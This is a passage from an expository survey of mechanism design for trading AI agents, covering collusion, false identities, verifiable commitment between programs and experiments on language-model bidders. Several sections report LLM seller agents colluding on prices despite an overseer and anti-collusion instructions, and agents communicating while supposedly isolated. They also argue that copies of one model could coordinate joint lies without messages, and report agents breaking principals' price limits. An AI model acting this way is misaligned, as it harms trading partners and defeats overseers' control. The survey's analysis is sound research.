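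Agents that bargain for their own ends might pay each other in computing time. An hour needn't be worth the same to both, because each can measure the value of the good in hours. But for computing time to work as money, each extra hour must be worth about as much to an agent as the last. Suppose an agent's utility is the logarithm of its computing time and it has 1,000 hours. Losing 10 hours lowers its utility only 1% more than gaining 10 raises it, but losing 500 lowers it 71% more than gaining 500 raises it. Computing time would therefore work as money only in deals that are small compared with the agents' holdings.

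The good being traded could also change what computing time is worth. If two agents bargain over a dataset that makes every hour of computing more productive, they are like the traders in Garratt and Pycia's model, and efficiency may require a lottery that gives one agent both the dataset and all the computing time. Control over resources is even harder to use as payment, because transferring it can change who can enforce the rest of the deal.

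Bounded goals cause a different problem. An agent that needs 100 hours for its only task gains nothing from the 101st, so nobody can pay it in hours once it has enough. If it has 60 hours and the task is useless unless finished, 30 more are also worthless to it. But a 75% chance of 40 more hours is worth three quarters as much as finishing the task for certain. If an agent maximizes expected utility, the value of such a chance is proportional to its probability, so agents with all-or-nothing goals could use chances of winning a fixed prize as money. This money is limited because an agent can't give up more than the chance it has or gain anything once it is certain to succeed. The agents would also need a draw that neither could rig and a prize that the loser couldn't withhold.

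## Collusion among the participants

Payments that make honesty best for each participant can still reward two participants for lying together. Incentive compatibility, whether Bayesian or dominant-strategy, only rules out gains from lying alone. It also assumes that each participant appears under one name.

### How a joint lie pays

In subsidised Groves trade, the buyer pays the value the seller reports, the seller receives the value the buyer reports, and an outsider covers the difference. The two can collude by having the buyer report 1 and the seller report 0. They then trade, the buyer pays nothing, and the seller receives 1. The outsider pays the full 1 whatever the true values are, compared with 1/6 on average when both are honest. If the good is truly worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller, each gains 0.3 by reporting honestly, while colluding raises the buyer's gain to 0.8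 and the seller's to 0.5. They can also split the money differently, and the buyer can return the good if the seller values it more.

The buyer and seller don't need a contract to keep to this plan, because each one's lie benefits the other and neither would gain by reporting truthfully instead. Once the seller reports 0, the buyer gets the good for free with any report above 0, and once the buyer reports 1, the seller receives 1 with any report below 1.

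The outsider's money makes this possible. The balanced expected-externality payments involve no outside money, so a buyer and a seller can only divide the gains from their own trade, and honest reports already make those gains as large as possible.

In a larger group, colluders can gain at the expense of the other participants. Suppose five people use Clarke's payments to decide on a project that would benefit two of them by 1 each and cost the other three 1 each. They should reject it. If one supporter claims a benefit of 4, the project goes ahead, but that supporter pays 2 for the harm to the others and ends up losing 1. If both supporters claim 4, neither pays anything, because each claim is enough on its own for the project to go ahead. The other three lose 3 in total.

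Sometimes there is no limit to how much agents can gain by colluding. In an example from *Efficient Teamwork*, one agent offers a project a tool that only a second agent needs, and the second offers to do the work with that tool. If the second agent lowers its asking price by x, each agent's offer appears to be worth x more. The mechanism then pays the two agents a total of 2x more for their contributions. After subtracting the x given up in the asking price, they gain x together, however large x is.

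Disagreement over how to share the gains won't necessarily stop colluders. *Honor Among Thieves* (Bachrach, 2010) proves that colluders in a multi-unit Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction can always divide their gains so that no subgroup would do better by itself.

### When colluders keep secrets from each other

In subsidised trade, the best joint lie is the same whatever the parties' values are, so they can collude without knowing each other's values. In other settings, the best joint lie often depends on the participants' private information. For example, suppliers who want only one of them to bid seriously must first find out whose cost is lowest, and each may lie to the others about its own cost. They therefore need a mechanism of their own, called a *side contract*.

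*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) models this problem with two people who each privately place a high or low value on a public good. A government chooses how much to supply and how much each person pays, and covers any shortfall with costly taxes. After both people accept the government's mechanism, a third party who knows neither value offers them a side contract that specifies what they will report to the government and pay each other. If either refuses, they report separately. The side contract must balance its budget, give both people reason to tell the third party their true values, and leave each at least as well off as they would be without it. Laffont and Martimort assume that the parties can enforce it, as a stand-in for the repeated dealings that sustain real collusion.

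If the two values are independent, the government can prevent collusion at no cost. A person's incentive to be honest depends only on their average payment for each report, so the government can keep those averages fixed and vary the payments with the other person's report so that the pair gains nothing from a joint lie.

If the values are correlated, the government would like to use Crémer and McLean's bets, which take away this freedom. But colluders can coordinate their reports so that they always win the bets. In the earlier trading example with ρ at 0.01, an outsider who extracts all the gains pays the buyer 122 whenever the seller reports 0, and offers the seller matching terms. If the buyer always reports 5 and the seller always reports 0, the outsider pays each of them 122 on top of the Groves payments.

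The government therefore cannot extract the full surplus. When correlation is weak, its best collusion-proof mechanism leaves people with high values a rent and supplies less than the efficient amount unless both report high values. As the correlation falls to zero, the outcome approaches the one for independent values, so the implausible jump in Crémer and McLean's result disappears. When the correlation is almost perfect, the government can come close to the first best. The two values then rarely differ, so it can undermine the side contract with little expected loss by supplying nothing when the reports differ.

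### Making the participants bear the risk

A designer who receives the same amount whatever the participants report can't lose from their lies. In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) build a general method on this idea, which they call "selling the firm" to the participants.

In their example, a buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers, whose costs are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. In a second-price auction the lower bidder does the job and receives the higher bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, one of them bids 1 and the buyer always pays 1.

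In Che and Kim's mechanism, the buyer instead pays a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, who must pay the lower bidder its bid to do the job. A supplier with cost c then bids 1/2 + c/3. With costs of 0.2 and 0.8, the bids are about 0.57 and 0.77. The cheaper supplier does the job and gains 0.37, and the other keeps 0.10. With costs of 0.8 and 0.9, both lose money. The suppliers expect the same payoffs as in an honest second-price auction, but they bear the risk that the job will be expensive. They can't gain by colluding, because the buyer's payment is fixed and the cheaper supplier already does the job.

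The same approach works for subsidised trade in the uniform example. The outsider pays each party a fixed 1/12, and the parties use the expected-externality payments between themselves. Every type is then willing to take part, trade is efficient, and the parties get no extra money from the outsider by reporting 1 and 0. But the subsidy might attract pairs who have nothing to trade.

A designer may also want an inefficient outcome, as when a monopolist restricts sales to raise its profit. The participants would then like to collude to reach the efficient outcome. But each has information the others lack, so they would have to pay each other information rents, and these exceed what is left after the designer takes its fixed amount. Their side contract fails for the same reason that voluntary trade fails in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

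This method works for any number of participants if their types are independent, but with correlated types it fails for two, as Laffont and Martimort's result suggests. When two participants have two types each, the designer has eight payments to choose and twelve conditions to meet. Adding a third participant with three types raises these numbers to 36 payments and only 29 conditions. With three or more participants, the method works for nearly all priors (except when there are exactly three with two types each), and the designer can extract the full surplus from participants who collude.

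If only some participants collude, they might take money from the honest ones. When types are independent, the designer can prevent this by making two known members of the coalition bear the risk, even without knowing who else belongs to it. This requires an intended outcome for which honesty and participation are each participant's best choice even after all types are known.

Che and Kim also assume that participants form the coalition only after accepting the mechanism. If the two suppliers could collude earlier, they might refuse the job whenever their costs exceeded 2/3. The participants must also be willing and able to bear losses, and the designer must know the prior.

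### Protecting the honest from a coalition

With three or more participants, two who lie together can exploit the expected-externality payments, which are calculated as if everyone else were honest. *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation* (Safronov, 2018) describes a mechanism in which each pair of participants compensate each other directly for the expected effects of their reports on one another. If values are private and independent, then before types are known, an honest participant's expected payoff is the same whether or not the others lie.

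A coalition therefore can't take anything from honest outsiders on average. It receives whatever remains of the total, so it does best when the outcome is efficient. The same guarantee rules out inefficient equilibria, another weakness of the original mechanism. But Safronov's *Efficient Coalition-Proof Full Implementation*, an earlier version of the paper, finds that it is almost always impossible to make honesty a dominant strategy for every coalition. The mechanism is also still subject to Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

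*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) uses guaranteed payoffs for honest participants in problems that unfold over time. In one such problem, where a group repeatedly allocates a single good, the resulting mechanism achieves at least 87.2% of the maximum possible utility.

### One participant under several names

A participant who can create extra accounts doesn't need a partner to collude. In subsidised trade, someone could register as both buyer and seller, report a value of 1 as buyer and a cost of 0 as seller, and collect 1 for selling a good to themselves. They could claim the fixed subsidy of 1/6 just as easily.

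Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, study auctions of several goods. Suppose a bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. Under Clarke's payments, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12. If it instead uses two names and bids 7 for one good under each, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, for a total of 10.

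False names can also make the outcome inefficient. If the first bidder valued each good at only 5.5, the rival should win. But the first bidder could enter the same two bids of 7 and get goods worth 11 for 10. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no efficient auction of this kind can make it a dominant strategy to bid honestly under a single name. Clarke's payments remain safe from false names if an extra bidder always adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present, which holds when the goods are substitutes in the sense used earlier for rebates.

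Two colluders can do even more damage. Suppose two honest bidders value the pair at 12 and 10, so the seller would receive 10 without collusion. If two colluders each bid 13 for a different good, they win both and pay nothing, because either bid alone would beat 12. They can do this even if each good is worth only 1 to them. If winners paid their own bids, the colluders would owe 26. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Revenue Failures and Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions and Exchanges with VCG Payments*, find that colluders can greatly reduce a seller's revenue or raise a buyer's costs under VCG payments, both in auctions and in exchanges where participants buy and sell.

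False names are a particular concern online. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) points out that digital identities cost almost nothing to create, but mechanism design usually treats each one as a separate participant. Some recent designs still depend on that assumption. For example, one of the exchange mechanisms in *Tight Characterizations of AMM Mechanism Design under Weak Efficiency* (2026) keeps traders honest only if each controls at most one identity.

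### Evidence from AI agents

Pricing algorithms raised concerns about collusion before language models did. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews the research. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated two competing sellers who used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Without communicating, the sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level, punish price cuts and then return to high prices. Some researchers attribute such results to algorithms that stop exploring too early. Outside simulations, profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both firms in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

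In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents, told only to maximise long-run profit, also quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the prompt affected the result.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that make bids and offers. Over 30 rounds, five sellers who valued each lot of metal at $80 faced five buyers who valued it at $100. In most conditions, the sellers could send each other messages.

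| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 sellers, no messages | $87.71 |
| GPT-4.1 sellers with messages | $90.52 |
| The same, with an overseer reading the messages | $86.24 |
| The same, with pressure from a chief executive to raise margins | $96.26 |
| The same, with both overseer and pressure | $96.16 |

Messages made the sellers coordinate more and ask for higher prices, but the uncertainty ranges for the first two trade prices overlap. The effect of pressure is much clearer, and the overseer did almost nothing to offset it. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, however, any price between $80 and $100 would clear this market, so a high price could reflect tough bargaining as well as collusion. The sellers' written reasoning is therefore important evidence, and it also showed more coordination when they could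 send messages.

Lee tested whether collusion depends on sellers using the same model. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating. The experiment covered 11 combinations of small models from four developers, with 20 runs of each. Profits were scored on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. Markets with four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 79%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek Flash 24%. Copies of GPT-5 nano earned no more than competitive sellers would, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

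Markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive overall than single-model markets, although those with one copy of each model were significantly less collusive. The model that pushed prices up most earned less than the other colluding models because they slightly undercut it. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with minimal reasoning, so stronger models might behave differently.

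Telling agents not to collude and isolating them from each other may not be enough to stop collusion. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which such instructions had no effect, while outside enforcement reduced collusion. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other.

### Copies that need no side contract

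None of these experiments tested Groves payments or bets on correlated values, but the theory suggests why copies of one model might collude under them. The lies in subsidised trade don't require trust, because neither party would gain by backing out, so the parties only have to settle on the same plan. Two copies that know the rules could do this without a message, a third party or a side payment, because each could work out that an extreme report costs it nothing and helps the other, and could expect the other to reach the same conclusion.

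Each copy still doesn't know what the other principals have told their copies. When the best joint lie depends on that information, the copies face the same problem as Laffont and Martimort's colluders, unless they can share the information and trust what they receive.

Using models from different developers might make it harder for agents to predict each other, but Lee's results suggest this isn't a reliable safeguard. Fixing the outsider's payment in advance is safer, since the traders then can't increase it by coordinating their reports, whichever models they run on. The outsider would still have to check that the buyer and seller act for different principals and that the good exists.

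## Verified disclosure and conditional commitment between programs

Collusion is profitable because a mechanism acts on whatever its participants report. If a buyer and a seller could prove their values instead, the incentive constraint would disappear. In the uniform example, they could trade whenever b exceeds s, at the price halfway between b and s. Neither would need an information rent to be honest, so they would need no subsidy. But each would still have to be willing to show its evidence.

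### When people disclose voluntarily

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie, because buyers can count them later and enforce a warranty. But the seller can say nothing, or say only that there are "at least six". Buyers should take silence to mean that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said so. They should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year, and economists call the result *unravelling*.

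Grossman's seller wants buyers to think highly of the product, but a buyer bargaining over a price wants to hide its value for the good from the seller. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, point out that if the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a buyer who proves a value of 0.8 will face a price of 0.8 and gain nothing. Unravelling can also fail if disclosure is costly, or if the other side doesn't know whether the informed party has evidence or doesn't draw the right conclusion from silence.

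Proving only part of the truth can work better. Suppose everyone knows that the seller's value is 0 and that the buyer's is uniform on [0, 1]. With no disclosure, the seller charges 1/2 and loses half the buyers. Now let the buyer prove only which range contains its value: 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4, and so on. The seller's best price is then the bottom of the range, which every buyer in that range accepts. The buyer's average gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6 and the seller's from 1/4 to 1/3. *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2018) proves that when the other party sets the price, an informed party's best disclosure plan is always partial and always makes trade efficient.

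Their result requires one party to have no private information. If both parties' values are private and the ranges they disclose overlap, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to the information they keep hidden.

### Programs that disclose only to each other

A buyer would gladly prove a value of 0.8 to a seller already committed to charging the halfway price. *Program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, offers a way to make such a commitment. Two players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching programs, because the other's program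 would then defect. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 about bargainers who commit themselves to a conditional choice.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extended the method to players with private information. Each player learns its type and then submits a program, which works as follows:

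1. It discloses the player's type to every other player whose program is the agreed one.
2. If all the programs are the agreed ones, it carries out its part of the agreed plan for the types disclosed.
3. If another player's program differs, it withholds the type from that player and joins the rest in punishing them.

The programs avoid going round in circles because each one checks what the others are, not what they will decide.

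DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibria of these games can produce exactly the payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan achieves them, possibly using a shared random draw. They are interim individually rational if each player, knowing only its own type, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff and kept their types hidden. In bilateral trade, the worst a party can do is refuse to trade, which leaves the other with zero. Trade at the halfway price never gives either party less than zero, so it is an equilibrium, even though the parties already know their values when they submit their programs.

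In 2013 Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem for players who can make conditional commitments but can't verifiably disclose their types. Without verifiable disclosure, the payoffs must also be incentive compatible, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit remains. A buyer with value 0.8 could submit the agreed program and still behave like a buyer with value 0.53. This isn't possible in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, because the buyer would have to prove a value it doesn't have.

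### A country with a weak point

The main example shows why the condition on disclosure matters. Two countries dispute a territory. The first offers a division, and if the second refuses, they fight. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong and which of two sites is its weak point. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also find the weak point, which the first country could then attack.

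Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war costs each side 0.1. The second country would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and the first country believes the second has a 20% chance of being strong. The first country's best offer is 0.2. A weak opponent accepts this, but a strong one expects 0.6 from war and fights. Letting inspectors in wouldn't help the strong country, because the first country would raise its offer only to 0.6 and would then attack the weak point.

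Conditional programs let the second country admit inspectors on the condition that the first country's program is committed to leaving the weak point alone and to conceding 0.7 to a strong opponent and 0.2 to a weak one. If the second country is strong, it gains 0.1, and if it is weak, it loses nothing. The first country's expected payoff rises from 0.68 to 0.70. Without verification, this division would fail because a weak country would claim to be strong.

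### Making the programs less brittle

A program that cooperates only with exact copies will punish a partner whose code differs by a single comment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that simulates the others and cooperates if they would disclose and cooperate too. Such programs would simulate each other without end, so at each level of simulation the program has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking. Shared random draws ensure that all copies do so together.

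This makes the program slightly exploitable. A player who deviates can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

A player must also convince the others that the code it shows them is the code that will act for it, and showing the code may expose the private information inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping strategy and private information in separate modules. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what they agree to disclose. If a copy tried to send anything else out, the box would delete everything inside it.

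Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives three reasons why even very capable AI systems might not use such methods:

- Building a more transparent successor could take time, and a system that spent this time might fall dangerously behind its rivals.
- AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves.
- A complex system's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarise, so that others could learn it only through expensive simulations.

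Clifton adds that partial progress could make matters worse, because more credible commitments might encourage more threats.

### Programs that demand different deals

The theorem allows many equilibria, and the players have to choose the same one. If b is 0.8 and s is 0.5, trade at any price between them is efficient. But if the buyer's program insists on 0.55 and the seller's on 0.75, they don't trade, however well each can read the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes a similar danger in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may be committed before either finds out what the other has done.

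Clifton replies that commitments can include a fallback for when they clash. A *safe Pareto improvement*, introduced by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, changes how the players bargain so that nobody ends up worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) illustrate the problem with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant's program can keep its demand but add a clause that switches to slot 3 if the demands clash and the other program has the same clause.

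The clause takes effect only when bargaining has failed, so adding it doesn't make a player worse off unless the other program punishes the player for adding it. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will always be willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each player. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that the players must commit simultaneously, with perfect credibility, and must know each other's payoffs.

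The guarantee does not help a buyer and a seller who can walk away. Each party's worst efficient deal is at a price that leaves it no gain, the same result as not trading. The guarantee is valuable when failing to agree does damage, as in a war.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses *token games*, in which players first commit to real actions that depend on symbolic moves, then choose those moves. In the paper's version of Chicken, each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second player would never choose to.

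The players agree that if both choose the "dare" token, they will actually dare with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which cuts the average loss to 2. For the other pairs of tokens, the second player concedes and the first shares the payoff of 8 with it. Every original payoff v becomes v/2 + 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before. No outcome is worse for either player and most are better, and the players don't need to agree on who would have backed down.

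Softer consequences might still encourage players to make higher demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem and reports that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements.

### Replacing a trusted mediator

Several technologies can do part of a mediator's work. *Secure multi-party computation* lets parties calculate a result from secret inputs without revealing them to each other. A buyer and a seller could learn whether b exceeds s and, if so, the price halfway between them. The two countries could calculate a division without revealing the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that existing versions for machine learning might help implement their programs. But the result can be wrong if a party enters false inputs.

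A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, use such proofs to replace a mediator who keeps the rules secret. They give the example of the poet Goethe, whose lawyer leaked his secret reserve price for a publishing deal to the publisher. In their protocol, the designer sends an encrypted commitment to a mechanism, with a proof that it is incentive compatible and that nobody loses by taking part. After the participants report their types, the designer announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the hidden rules. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, participants can trust these proofs about the designer's conduct, but the proofs don't verify that the participants' reports are true.

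The same kind of proof can show which AI model produced an output, but generating the proof is slow. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

Trusted hardware is faster. Some processors can shield a program from the computer's owner and sign a statement of which code they loaded. This is close to what conditional programs need, but anyone who extracts the signing key can forge the statement. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted such keys from up-to-date Intel server processors, using physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. Each trading partner is therefore safer if the other's program runs on a machine the other can't physically access, but whoever keeps that machine then becomes a kind of mediator.

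An operator can also cheat without breaking any code. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who communicates privately with each bidder. In a second-price auction, the auctioneer can charge a bidder who offered $100 a price of $99 when the next bid was only $60, because the bidder can't tell that the $99 bid was made up. An auction is *credible* if the auctioneer can't profit by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder could detect. Akbarpour and Li prove that if an auction maximises revenue and only winners pay, it can't be credible, make honesty a dominant strategy and take only one round of bids all at once. A first-price auction is credible and takes one round, but bidders offer less than the item is worth to them. An ascending auction is credible and makes honesty a dominant strategy, but takes many rounds. It is credible because an auctioneer who invents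 bids to raise the price risks driving away the real bidders.

The problem also affects bilateral trade. An operator who passes on a seller's price of 0.5 could quote the buyer 0.6 and keep the difference. A public posted price prevents this, because both sides can see it. Credibility is harder to achieve when the seller's cost is private. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the best first-price auction is then no longer credible, although an ascending auction can be.

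Another solution uses cryptography. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), bidders first send the auctioneer sealed commitments to their bids. The auctioneer forwards these to everyone, and then the bidders reveal their bids. The auctioneer could still commit to many fake bids and reveal only the useful ones, so the auction fines bidders who don't reveal, and the fine has to be large enough to make this unprofitable.

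*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the three-way conflict to markets where, for example, a personal AI agent buys computing services in a smart building. In the paper's test markets, an operator who invented bidders could raise its revenue by about 0.9% to 2.2% of the market's expected total value. Public broadcasts and cryptographic commitments prevent this. Separating the operator from the revenue also prevents it, but even a small stake in the revenue brings the incentive back.

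### What the principal can still hide

These methods can prove which program ran and whether it followed the rules, but not how much its principal values the good. A buyer who values the good at 0.8 can tell its agent that the value is 0.53. The agent's code and instructions would pass every inspection, and its disclosure would match them. The buyer would still profit from the lie, just as it would by understating its value under the halfway price. The incentive to lie has moved from the agent to the person or company instructing it. An agent that traded for itself would have its goals in its own weights, but the other side would need a reliable way to read them.

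Some values can be proved with outside evidence. For example, a seller of computing time could show a signed electricity bill or another buyer's binding offer for the same hours. Buyers have less to show, because what a good is worth to them usually depends on their plans. But in the uniform example, only one side needs proof. If the seller can prove s, the parties can trade at a price of s, which the buyer accepts exactly when b exceeds s. Trade is then efficient, voluntary and balanced. However, the buyer gets the entire gain, so the seller has no reason to produce the proof unless something else obliges it to.

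## How language-model agents behave in trading mechanisms

Even a principal with every reason to be honest depends on its agent to report the principal's value correctly. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested agents that run on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some agents report their values almost perfectly, but a small change in the wording of the rules can make others fail.

### Same auction, different model

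Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two open models from Meta in 30 Vickrey auctions each, with three bidders whose values were, for example, 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled its true value every time, but Llama 3.1 8B's did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors don't change who wins when the runner-up bids 65, but a bid of 75 would have lost to a rival bidding 85, so an efficient outcome is weak evidence of truthful bidding.

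The same models did less well at bargaining. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. The agents preferred different goods, and each valued a unit of its preferred good at 2 and a unit of the other at 1. If each takes all of its preferred good, each gets 200, compared with 150 from an even split. In free conversation the agents agreed at least 90% of the time, but their agreements captured about 75% of the possible total, no more than an even split would. A fixed format for offers raised this figure to 84% for Scout and left it at 76% for the smaller model. The agents had instructions to keep their values private except where the rules called for disclosure, which may have made the better trade harder to find.

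If results depend on the model, principals will choose their models strategically. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) treats this choice as a game, using recorded payoffs from bargaining between pairs of 13 models. The game's only equilibrium is inefficient. A mediator that limits both principals to Google's Gemini models raises their total payoff by 11%, but only if it also bans Gemini 1.5 Flash, which would otherwise create a second, worse equilibrium. A mediator that recommends models and gives vouchers when both principals comply raises the total by 30%, but someone has to fund the vouchers, which cost 10% of the original total.

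Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated these gains from existing data and did not test a mediator on live agents. Their mediator also does not collect reports of what the good is worth to anyone, so it does not solve the problem of honest reporting.

### Truth-telling when it is the best strategy

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) studied second-price auctions with three bidders and values between $0 and $49. Four older models bid too little, whereas people usually bid too much. The average shortfall was $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. The agents' most common plan was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

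These models did better when the price rose in steps and they only had to decide whether to stay in, with the average underbid falling to between $0.10 and $1.20. Explaining the sealed-bid auction better also helped. The average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95 when the prompt explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays, and to $1.29 when the prompt set out what happens after winning and after losing. Asking agents to think about the other bidders made their bids worse. The agents' written reasons didn't improve along with their bids, so a platform can't judge how well an agent will bid from its explanation.

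Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid within about three cents of their true values on average. But when the prompt described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70, while GPT-5 was unaffected. In its faulty plans, Sonnet 5 assumed that winners pay their own bids, and it correctly derived the best bid for that kind of auction, two thirds of its value. In the uniform trading example, a buyer's agent that made this mistake under Groves or expected-externality payments would reduce the gains from trade by 11%.

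Agents may also be honest for reasons that have little to do with incentives. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had five agents on each side of a market form pairs, with 100 trials per setting. Centralised mechanisms generally produced more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation. Agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people do in comparable experiments. But top trading cycles, a mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy, didn't always produce more honesty than one that sometimes rewards lying.

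This suggests that some agents are honest by habit, much as GPT-4o shaded its bids by habit. A trading mechanism that relied on this honesty could do better than the second best, but only until principals learned to instruct their agents differently.

### Expected payments and beliefs about others

A first-price auction tests whether an agent can use a prior, but a second-price auction doesn't, because its best bid is the same whatever the others do. Suppose values in a first-price auction are uniform between 0 and 49 and two rivals each bid two thirds of their value. A bid of p beats both with probability (1.5p/49)², so a bidder with value v wants to maximise p²(v − p), which makes the best bid 2v/3.

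*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with such benchmarks. The table gives each model's average error as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to all bidders, but each has only a noisy estimate of that value.

| Model | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
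|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.08% | 0.2% | 30% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 3% | 60% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 10% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 9% | 60% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 55% | 54% | 32% |

Most cells for private values are based on about 90 bids, and most for common values on about 30. GPT-5-mini, the only model of the five that reasons at length before answering, was almost exactly right with private values. Its bids are consistent with the stated prior, but the formula for this auction is a standard textbook result, so the bids don't show that the model could work out expected payments under an unfamiliar mechanism or distribution.

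The common-value results suggest that language-model agents may trade poorly when values are interdependent. In a common-value auction, the bidder with the highest estimate has probably overestimated the item's value and should allow for this when it bids. Even GPT-5-mini was far from the benchmark in these auctions. It also failed at the simplest format, in which the price rises, because in every run it stated the best strategy instead of answering at each price, and so produced no usable bids.

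### Keeping to the principal's limit

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent, each with a private limit on the price, exchanged messages and binding offers for up to ten rounds. Five models played both roles, against each other and against themselves, in 15,000 negotiations. In a third of these, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so any deal would break at least one principal's limit.

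When a worthwhile deal existed, agents broke their price limits less than 1% of the time. When none existed, buyers' agents almost never broke their limits, but some sellers' agents did under pressure. GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of such negotiations with OpenAI's o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. The agents had instructions to check every price against the limit first. A principal can therefore lose from a mechanism that satisfies its participation constraint in theory, because its agent accepts terms the principal would have refused.

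Agents closed between 86% and 98% of the worthwhile deals, depending on the model and role. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the limits were only partly private. Agents could look up an item's past prices, and the seller's limit was always between 60% and 90% of the lowest past price. For the items taken from Craigslist, the recorded high price was twice the low one. A posted price at 90% of the low price would have closed 89% of the worthwhile deals for these items and captured 98% of the gains.

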